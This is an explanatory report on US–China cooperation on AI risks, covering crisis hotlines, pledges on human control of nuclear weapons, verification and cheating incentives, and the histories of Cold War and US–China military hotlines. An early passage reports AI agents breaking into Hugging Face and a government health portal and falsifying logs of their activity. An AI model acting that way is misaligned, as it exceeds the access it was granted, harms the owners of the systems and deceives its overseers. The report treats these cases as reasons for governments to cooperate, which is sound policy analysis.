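# US–China cooperation on AI risks: crisis hotlines, human control of nuclear weapons and export-control relief

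## What the two governments could agree on, and when a promise can be checked

The United States and China cooperate on AI risks to keep accidents, false alarms and misuse of artificial intelligence from growing into a crisis between them, while their companies and armed forces go on competing. Officials discussed these risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then lapsed until Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to resume them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Trump administration officially calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

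A few companies build the leading models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States; DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in China. All of them depend on compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models, which comes from specialised processors called AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and for the largest models it uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. American export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese buyers can get. The H200 is the most advanced one they may buy, and only under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted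 chips in data centres abroad.

The best American AI models are several months ahead of China's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (December 2026) estimates that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

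### Why two rivals would cooperate, and what each fears

AI accidents give the two governments their clearest reason to cooperate. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs of their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases and cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who says an agent's unauthorised entry into computers in either country would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other.

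If the next such agent got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly, and with little evidence, whether it was a fault or an attack. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that when trust is low, a false warning or an unintended cyber action could easily be mistaken for deliberate hostility and draw retaliation.

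Both governments also worry about misuse by third parties. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and it withheld the model from the public. A criminal group with such a model could attack hospitals or banks in either country. Officials said that shared alarm over Mythos prompted the two governments to explore reviving the talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has since described the policy as competing on AI while working together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings.

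The Chinese side's main fear is being slowed down. At Geneva, the American delegation wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control, but the Chinese delegation dismissed this as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative involving limits "as being a trap". The suspicion has some basis. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support separate talks on safety but openly describe the aim of export controls as limiting the capabilities of Chinese models.

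Americans mostly fear being overtaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if American companies slow down by more than their present lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him and reports that when Qian, who wrote it, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

The leader may also be able to pause for longer than its lead in months before the follower catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and learns much of what it knows from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and takes 12 months to catch up. But the 12 months is an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under that assumption, copying must supply about 81% of the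 follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

Both fears stem from the possibility of deceit. A government that limits its AI while its rival only pretends to do so gives that rival an advantage. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that states will therefore refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust the other side to comply.

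### Four kinds of measure

The proposals on the table differ in how much they ask of each government, and they sort into four kinds:

- Communication: the two sides tell each other things. A hotline, meaning a standing, direct link between governments or militaries for use in a crisis, belongs here, and so do regular meetings of experts.
- A declared pledge: a government states what it will or will not do, as Biden and Xi did on nuclear weapons.
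- A limit on capability: the parties accept a ceiling on what they may build or run, for instance on the size of training runs.
- An exchange of concessions: one government takes a step because the other takes a different one. The United States might ease its chip controls in return for specified safety measures, and keep the right to reimpose them.

Communication and many pledges are confidence-building measures, a Cold War diplomatic term for steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they may build.

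For now, MacCarthy and Schonander want officials only to share methods of testing models and reducing their risks, with each country then acting in parallel for its own reasons. They reject any bargain in which China gets better chips for restricting its open models (those that anyone can download and modify). Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, wants to go further, with agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's, but he would also keep export controls out of the talks. Xiao proposes emergency contact points between agencies as a start, but also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. That would itself be a small concession, which suggests that talks on AI risks will be hard to keep separate from export controls in practice.

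### What each side can see

Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping an agreement. The amount of evidence available depends on observability, which here means how much of the conduct covered by the agreement an outsider can detect.

Some of what goes into AI is physical and hard to hide. A large training run needs a large data centre, a great deal of electricity, and chips from factories that take years to build. Satellites can photograph all of this infrastructure. Software and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, are easier to hide because anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Military procedures are just as hard to observe, since satellite images can't show whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or merely approved it.

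Nuclear arms control was easier to verify because it dealt mostly with physical objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts could validate such a measurement against an objective standard, but that no comparable method detects a harmful outcome from an AI system in advance.

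Satellite images of data centres are therefore of limited use for checking an agreement on AI, which would usually concern what the chips are doing. Two data centres that look identical from orbit may be running a customer service chatbot and a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that large numbers of chips are being used as the operator declares, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The report describes six largely independent ways to do this, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, though how well they would work is unclear. The technical methods will probably remain open to circumvention until engineers have done much more work on them.

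*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful. It considers verification of many agreements likely feasible, even at short notice, given substantial political will and some participation by the country under inspection. According to the paper, verification could still be undermined by better algorithms, training spread across many sites, and operators who disguise what their chips are running. On either account, monitoring from outside will not be enough to verify a limit on capability.

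### When cheating pays

A simple test shows how good the checking has to be. Let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating in time to respond, L the cheater's loss in that case, and G the net gain from cheating if nobody notices, all compared with keeping the agreement. The cheater gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so cheating does not pay when

pL > (1 − p)G.

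Complying is the better choice when p, the chance of detection, exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss if caught. Suppose G is 10 and L is 30. The threshold is then 10/40, or 0.25. If the chance of detection is only 0.2, the expected gain from cheating is 8 and the expected loss is 6, so cheating is better. At 0.3, the expected gain is 7 and the expected loss is 9, so complying is better. If L falls to 10, the threshold doubles to 0.5.

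L matters as much as p. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority compels states to keep arms-control agreements, so they generally rely on reciprocity. L therefore depends on what the other government is able and willing to do in response, such as resuming its own programme or reimposing controls. If it would rather do nothing, L is close to zero and even excellent detection will not deter violations.

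Gan works through a fuller version for a joint pause in AI development. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody stops it, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. So G is 0.7, L is 1.5, and the threshold is about a 32% chance of detection. At that detection rate, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that regards a rival's secret breakthrough as a catastrophe will want a much higher chance of detection than is needed just to remove the incentive to cheat.

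An agreement can pass the test when it is signed and fail it a year later, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Compute keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a follower that starts to cheat later needs less time to overtake. It needs 12 months if it starts at the outset, 8.6 if it starts after a year and 5.7 after two. If inspectors keep up the same effort throughout, their chance of detecting the cheating in time drops from 32% to about 24% and then 17%.

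When p is near zero, the size of L hardly matters, so the promise holds only if G is zero or less, meaning each side would keep it anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander read the 2024 nuclear statement this way, arguing that the governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but each had its own reasons for the policy. Such a pledge can still signal intentions, but it will not stop a government from breaking it once its interests change.

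A broader pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI is less reliable. Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to this, but no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. If faster decisions win battles, G may well be positive here, and neither government can observe what happens inside the other's command posts.

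A hotline needs little verification, because either side can call to check that the line works. But someone has to answer and believe what they hear. Xiao notes that much of the expertise on advanced AI is in companies and universities, while government has the authority to handle a crisis, so the official on duty may be unable to judge a technical explanation. Each government also has to know about an incident before it can warn the other. Triolo says in the VOA report on the channel that both would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

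### What the test leaves out

The inequality assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent party. If they do so with probability f, and the accused suffers the same loss L, then complying carries an expected loss of fL and the condition becomes (p − f)L > (1 − p)G. With G = 10, L = 30 and f = 0.1, the required chance of detection rises from 0.25 to 0.325. False alarms are a realistic prospect between these two governments. American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. China's national vulnerability database listed what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

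The formula also omits the security risk of inspection. Gan counts the resources that inspection consumes but does not address an objection from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a state. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is running may learn how to copy the system or where to attack the site.

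Domestic politics can block an agreement that passes the test. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and members of Congress are pressing for tighter chip controls regardless of the talks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states were less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a lower priority, but expected the difference to shrink as the risks became more pressing. Good incentives don't guarantee cooperation either. In Gan's model, both countries race if each expects the other to, however good the monitoring is.

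Nobody knows G, and even the present gap depends on how it is measured. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind on one benchmark, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited a different index, on which the top Chinese model scored 47 and the top American one 65, a gap of 28%.

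The value of closing that gap is even less certain. If Gan's follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the follower overtakes the leader for a while, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first. The gain from cheating therefore depends on how useful a temporary lead is. A government that expects to use such a lead, for instance in a cyber campaign, will set G high, while one that thinks only the finish matters will set it near zero. With L at 30, raising G from 10 to 60 increases the required chance of detection from 25% to 67%, so two governments could accept the same inequality and still disagree about whether an inspection scheme is good enough.

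## The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963

The first hotline between nuclear rivals opened on 30 August 1963 and connected Washington with Moscow. It was useful only if officials at both ends kept it ready and used it in time.

### Eleven and a half hours for one letter

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to each other through their embassies. In *Embassy Moscow*, Mullins (2013) quotes the American ambassador describing a week of "translating, encoding and dispatching a dozen major communications".

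Khrushchev's offer of a settlement reached the American embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time on 26 October (9:43 a.m. in Washington). It arrived at the State Department in four parts between 6 p.m. and 9 p.m., according to Chang and Kornbluh's *A Chronology of Events* (1998). The White House had the full text at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the embassy received it. The embassy's telegram (Khrushchev, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962) is marked 7 p.m. in Moscow, or noon in Washington, so encoding and transmission seem to have taken at least six hours, and translation probably took less.

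The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, in which Khrushchev also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. On 28 October he announced over the radio that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba, and Kennedy replied before the official text had reached him. Radio was fast but public, and Kennedy wanted no public deal over Turkey, so his brother Robert handled that part of the bargain in secret meetings with the Soviet ambassador.

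One incident that weekend shows why a fast private line might matter. On 27 October an American U-2 aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, apparently carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles, went up to help it home. After Khrushchev complained, Kennedy replied that the plane was unarmed, had been collecting air samples and had made a navigational error. His reply, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), went to the Soviet embassy about 30 hours after the incident.

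Faster messages would not have removed all the confusion. The two Soviet letters contradicted each other because Khrushchev had changed his terms.

The strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested a direct line to American officials in 1958, before the crisis, according to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. In 1962 both governments included a direct line in their disarmament proposals, but the Soviet Union offered it only as part of a much larger package. That December the United States proposed it as a separate step. The Soviet government accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls the memorandum the first bilateral arms control agreement between them.

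### How the line worked

The hotline used teleprinters, which print out text typed by an operator at the other end, instead of telephones. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that this gave leaders time to read and then respond, whereas on a telephone they would have had to rely on instant translation. Text also reduced the risk of an emotional outburst or a badly chosen phrase.

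Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so the sender chose the exact words and the recipient's own translators worked on them. Each government needed machines that could print the other's alphabet, so each sent the other four sets of teleprinters.

The hotline had two routes, described in the annex to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' own traffic and served as a backup if the cable failed. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with a bulldozer, according to the Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*.

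The two governments encrypted the hotline with machines from a Norwegian manufacturer instead of their own, so that neither had to reveal how it protected its other communications. The machine combined each character of a message with a random character from a tape that the operators used only once. Nobody without a copy of the tape could read the message, even if they knew how the machine worked. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send and delivered copies through its embassy in the other's capital.

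The memorandum specifies the equipment in detail but gives few rules for the people running it. It required each government to name a responsible agency, keep the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Beyond that, the link depended on staffing and routine. The Pentagon kept operators and translators at its terminal around the clock, and the two sides tested both circuits every day. The first American test message was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which uses every letter of the alphabet. The Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the sunset in Moscow.

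These tests couldn't show whether a message would get from the operator to the leader. The first Soviet crisis message arrived in 1967, after nearly four years of daily tests. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had to have the line extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident, a researcher's website.

Upgrades made the link faster and more reliable. In September 1971 the governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through an American-built system and one through Soviet satellites, but these did not enter service until January 1978. The *Annex to the Agreement*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, required both sides to keep the old circuits running until the new ones worked and their agencies agreed to drop the old ones. A companion agreement on nuclear accidents named some occasions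 for using the line, such as missile launches that the other side might misunderstand, whereas the 1963 memorandum had referred only to a "time of emergency".

In July 1984 the two sides agreed to add fax machines, which could send a page in 6 to 15 seconds and could also send maps, charts and photographs. The operators tested the fax for several years and kept the teleprinters as the main link until 1988.

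Even so, a Harvard group cited by Miller warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange".

### The Middle East war of June 1967

Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967. The Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria, and the United States supported Israel. That morning the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, sent what the State Department's *Editorial Note* identifies as the first substantive message on the hotline. It left at 7:47 a.m. Washington time and President Lyndon Johnson replied 70 minutes later, at 8:57, according to the archive's note to Kosygin's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967). The same exchange would have taken most of a day in 1962.

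But neither side had used the line in the three weeks before the war, when Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as an act of war. Kosygin's first message could also have waited a few hours. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted it before the fighting began, partly because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt when Syria and Jordan were already involved.

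The exchange grew to 20 messages by 10 June. Its clearest success was in countering the accusation that the United States had taken part in the attack. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had made the accusation, and the Soviet press had repeated it. American officials had already protested through ordinary diplomatic channels without much effect. On 6 June Johnson wrote to Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". He had deliberately kept the Sixth Fleet away from the fighting, as Soviet crews in the Mediterranean were in a position to know. Moscow asked them whether American planes had joined in, and they reported that none had. The accusation then disappeared from the Soviet media.

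Moscow took the complaint seriously because it came over the hotline, and found it believable because of the Soviet ships. A foreign government would find it much harder to check an AI company's account of what its software had done. Kosygin never told Johnson the result of the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the Sixth Fleet sent aircraft towards it. Soviet observers could have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the planes were going only to investigate. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the information to Nasser at once and told Johnson so. The State Department had also telephoned the Soviet embassy, and the planes had turned back by 11:25 a.m., according to a chronology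 in the Jewish Virtual Library. Even here the hotline was one of several channels, but it reached Kosygin first.

On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to send an ultimatum. He warned of a clash that could lead to a "grave catastrophe" and said that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take any necessary steps, including military ones. Four days earlier, Johnson had used the Sixth Fleet's distance from the war as proof of good faith. He now ordered it towards the Syrian coast and wanted Moscow to notice.

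Johnson's written replies were milder. He made no counter-threat and told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. Kosygin answered that his information from Syria showed otherwise. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours before the fighting stopped. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed decisions in Washington. Miller notes that Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, and judges that the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment.

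The hotline was also much faster than the procedures and other channels around it. On 6 June about ten hours passed between a decision by the Soviet leadership and the message announcing it. Soviet diplomats at the UN had so few instructions that a deputy foreign minister eventually called New York on an open telephone line. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer arranged to have lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time the two met.

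### Pressure, protest and thin evidence

Later hotline messages were often meant to pressure the other government. During the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, Henry Kissinger helped draft one "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, as he put it in his memoirs. In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The following night he sent a more alarming message through the Soviet ambassador, threatening to act alone if the United States would not join him in enforcing the ceasefire. The United States then raised the alert level of its forces around the world. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter sent what he later called the toughest message of his presidency, but the troops stayed for nine years.

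The American government's commentary on the 1963 memorandum states that the line "has proved its worth", but gives little evidence for this beyond the naval messages of 1967. It mentions that the line was used in 1973 but does not describe any effect. Simon and Simon wrote in 2017 that researchers could readily access only the 1967 correspondence, and even that leaves the Soviet side's reasoning mostly to guesswork.

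By the late 1960s, ordinary diplomatic communications were as fast as the hotline, so speed doesn't explain why leaders kept using it. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that choosing the hotline signals a willingness to trust each other for the length of the crisis, provided both leaders see it as a crisis and keep the exchange private. They test this on the crises of 1967 and 1973, which both ended in superpower cooperation. Without a case that ended badly for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the hotline helped or the leaders would have cooperated anyway. Egilsson (2003), in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, is more sceptical, finding that governments increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than usefulness in a crisis.

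### Incidents at sea and daily notifications

Most of the dangerous encounters between rival militaries never reach a head of government. In May 1967, a month before the Middle East war, Soviet destroyers collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. Crews on both sides routinely shadowed the other's ships at close range, cut across their course and aimed guns at them.

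The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required US and Soviet ships to stay clear of the other navy's formations, announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals, and stop simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other. Each navy took its complaints to the other through naval attachés, and officers from both met every year to review them.

These rules are unusually easy to verify because the crew of the threatened ship sees the violation happen. In terms of the earlier test, the chance of detection is close to 1, the penalty is quick because the threatened ship's navy can retaliate in kind the next day, and the gain from harassing a destroyer is small. The agreement worked less well when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right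 to sail there.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers brought the same kind of routine to nuclear forces. The two governments agreed to create them in September 1987 and opened the link between them on 1 April 1988. The link used much the same technology as the hotline but connected offices instead of leaders. The American centre is in the State Department, where duty officers send and receive standard notices about missile tests, weapons movements and coming inspections. Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day.

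The hotline's operators had mostly practised on test messages, but the centres' staff handled real ones every day, so they knew what a normal notice looked like and whom to call about a strange one. In 2013 the United States and Russia wanted a way to exchange warnings about malicious software that either might mistake for an attack. According to the Crypto Museum, they asked the centres, which already had a reliable link, to set up and maintain the new one.

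Good staff could not keep information flowing once a government decided to withhold it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the treaty's notifications. It said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

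## Military telephone links between Washington and Beijing

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up two telephone links, held regular maritime safety talks and agreed on written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Yet in several crises Chinese officials have refused or ignored American calls. The difficulty has been over who in Beijing may answer and what answering would signal, and nobody has blamed the equipment.

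### Who holds each line

Either government can break off military contact, and both have done so. The United States suspended it in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown, and President Bill Clinton resumed it in 1993 (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*). The two governments set up the main telephone links in the years that followed.

| Link | Year | Who is at each end | How contact starts |
|---|---|---|---|
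| Leaders' line | 1998 | The White House and Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound | Staff arrange a time |
| Maritime consultation agreement | 1998 | Officers of the two militaries | Scheduled meetings |
| Defence telephone link | 2008 | The Pentagon and China's defence ministry | One ministry asks the other for a call |
| Memorandum on notifying major military activities | 2014 | The two defence ministries | Voluntary notice |
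| Memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air | 2014 | Ships' captains and pilots | Radio or signals on the spot |

The maritime agreement commits the two militaries to meet and talk about safety. Unlike the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, it has no rules for handling ships. The two sides first agreed on such rules in 2014. The rules are voluntary and covered only ships until 2015, when an annex on encounters between aircraft was added. Officers still use both agreements. At talks in Shanghai in November 2026, they reviewed how the rules had worked over the year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

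The memorandum on notification initially covered strategy papers and the observation of exercises, and it does not oblige either side to announce missile launches. China warned the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the warning. But that was a single voluntary notice, whereas Washington and Moscow exchanged notices daily under New START.

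The defence telephone link opened in April 2008 with a call of about half an hour from Defense Secretary Robert Gates to his new Chinese counterpart, General Liang Guanglie. Gates congratulated Liang on his promotion, and the two agreed on the value of dialogue (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*). Liang also demanded an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to AFP's *US And Chinese Defense Chiefs Open Hotline* (2008). The dispute over Taiwan later interrupted military contacts several times.

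The defence telephone link works by appointment, unlike the Moscow hotline, where a message could arrive without the recipient's consent. An American official who wants to speak to the Chinese defence minister sends a request, the ministry's staff ask whether the minister will take the call, and the two sides settle a time. The Chinese military's Office for International Military Cooperation handles this kind of contact. It manages foreign relations and has no command over ships or aircraft.

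In September 2015 the two militaries added an annex on using the telephone link in a crisis. It states that nobody can predict when a crisis will come, but it makes notification voluntary and leaves all their other obligations unchanged. An unanswered call therefore doesn't violate the annex, which gives the caller no remedy.

The two governments have also disagreed about which officials should speak to each other. China's defence minister has a largely diplomatic role, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the armed forces. In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin sought a call with the commission's vice-chairman, Xu Qiliang, but China offered the defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Austin and Wei first spoke in April 2022, fifteen months after Austin took office.

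### The EP-3 collision of 2001

The leaders' line failed in an early crisis. On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Clinton called the bombing a mistake and tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang didn't speak to him until 14 May.

Shortly after 9 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, and Chinese forces detained its 24 crew members.

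The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, knew senior Chinese officers personally, but they did not take his calls. An assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, met him that evening, about twelve hours after the collision, and blamed the American aircraft. American diplomats first saw the crew late on 3 April, more than 60 hours after the landing.

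The defence telephone link did not yet exist, and the maritime agreement had no emergency procedure. The leaders' line was available, but President George W. Bush and Jiang did not speak during the crisis. Jiang left for a tour of Latin America on 4 April.

If a call had been answered, the two governments could have agreed within an hour or two on when diplomats would see the crew. China probably wouldn't have released the crew much sooner, because the governments spent most of the eleven days arguing over an apology. It released them after Prueher signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without verbal clearance.

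### Cancelled talks and a declined call

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 4 August China's military began large live-fire exercises around the island, raising the risk of accidents. The next day China's foreign ministry cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement, all of which were meant to prevent accidents.

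In 2022 the Chinese government stopped routine military meetings with the United States but left open the defence telephone link meant for emergencies, with no guarantee that anyone would answer it. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes this as a suspension of "the hotline", but the link was not on the ministry's list of suspensions. Austin and Wei also met in Cambodia that November.

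The next crisis came in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. American officials said it was for surveillance, and the Chinese government called it a civilian weather airship. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina at 2:39 p.m. on Saturday 4 February, which was 3:39 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei.

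On 7 February the Pentagon announced that China had declined the call. Two days later China's defence ministry said it had done so because the shooting down of the balloon had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Diplomatic contact continued, and although Secretary of State Antony Blinken had postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, he met China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich on 18 February.

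The missed call had no dangerous consequences. The balloon carried no crew and the Chinese government had been protesting publicly for days, so it was unlikely to mistake the American action for something larger. The refusal is therefore better evidence of Chinese policy than of how an unanswered call might let a crisis escalate.

### Calls that got through

In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared a US attack around the time of the presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned General Li Zuocheng, head of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department, on 30 October to tell him that no attack was coming. They spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, and Milley assured Li that the American government was stable.

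Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed the October call, and that the Chinese side had requested the January call on 31 December, before the riot. The January call took place eight days after the request. That is fast enough to correct a misjudgement that has been building for weeks, but far too slow after a collision. It is impossible to say whether the calls prevented anything. The United States was not planning an attack, and the public account of what alarmed Chinese leaders comes from Americans.

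Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California on 15 November 2023. General Charles Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart that December. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and maritime talks in April. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video to the Chinese commander responsible for the South China Sea. Two months later Dong Jun, China's defence minister, refused to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin in Laos because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

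Talks between regional commanders then lapsed for two years. They resumed in Canada in September 2026, when Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### Why calls go unanswered

Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the couple of times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. One explanation is that Chinese officers lack the authority to answer. The armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and an officer who speaks to an American general before the leadership has settled its position risks his career.

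The first hours of the EP-3 crisis fit this explanation well. It was a Sunday morning, the leadership depended on the military's own account of the collision, and nobody below the top could safely say whose fault it was. The eight-day wait in January 2021 is also what one would expect if every call needs approval from above. The balloon incident fits poorly, because the Chinese government had published its position by 9 February and still did not want the call.

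Another view is that Chinese leaders withhold contact in protest. Chinese officials' own statements support this. The foreign ministry listed the cancellation of talks in 2022 among its countermeasures to Pelosi's visit, and the defence ministry blamed American conduct for the call that did not take place in 2023. China had also suspended military exchanges in 2008 and 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan.

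Sanctions have also obstructed military talks. Li Shangfu, who became defence minister in March 2023, had been under American sanctions since 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and he refused to meet Austin in Singapore that June while they remained in force. When American lawmakers visited Beijing in September 2025 to ask for more military talks, Dong told them to "remove disruptive and restrictive factors", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Adam Smith, one of the lawmakers, argued that AI, drones and cyber weapons were changing so fast that the two militaries needed to talk to avoid misreading each other.

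But Beijing does not always withhold contact in protest. In the ten days before Milley's first call, the Trump administration notified Congress of more than $4 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, and Li Zuocheng took the call anyway. If the intelligence was right, Chinese leaders thought they might be attacked and wanted to hear from Washington. That suggests they withhold contact when they judge the danger low enough to do without it. If so, that is somewhat reassuring, provided they judge the danger correctly.

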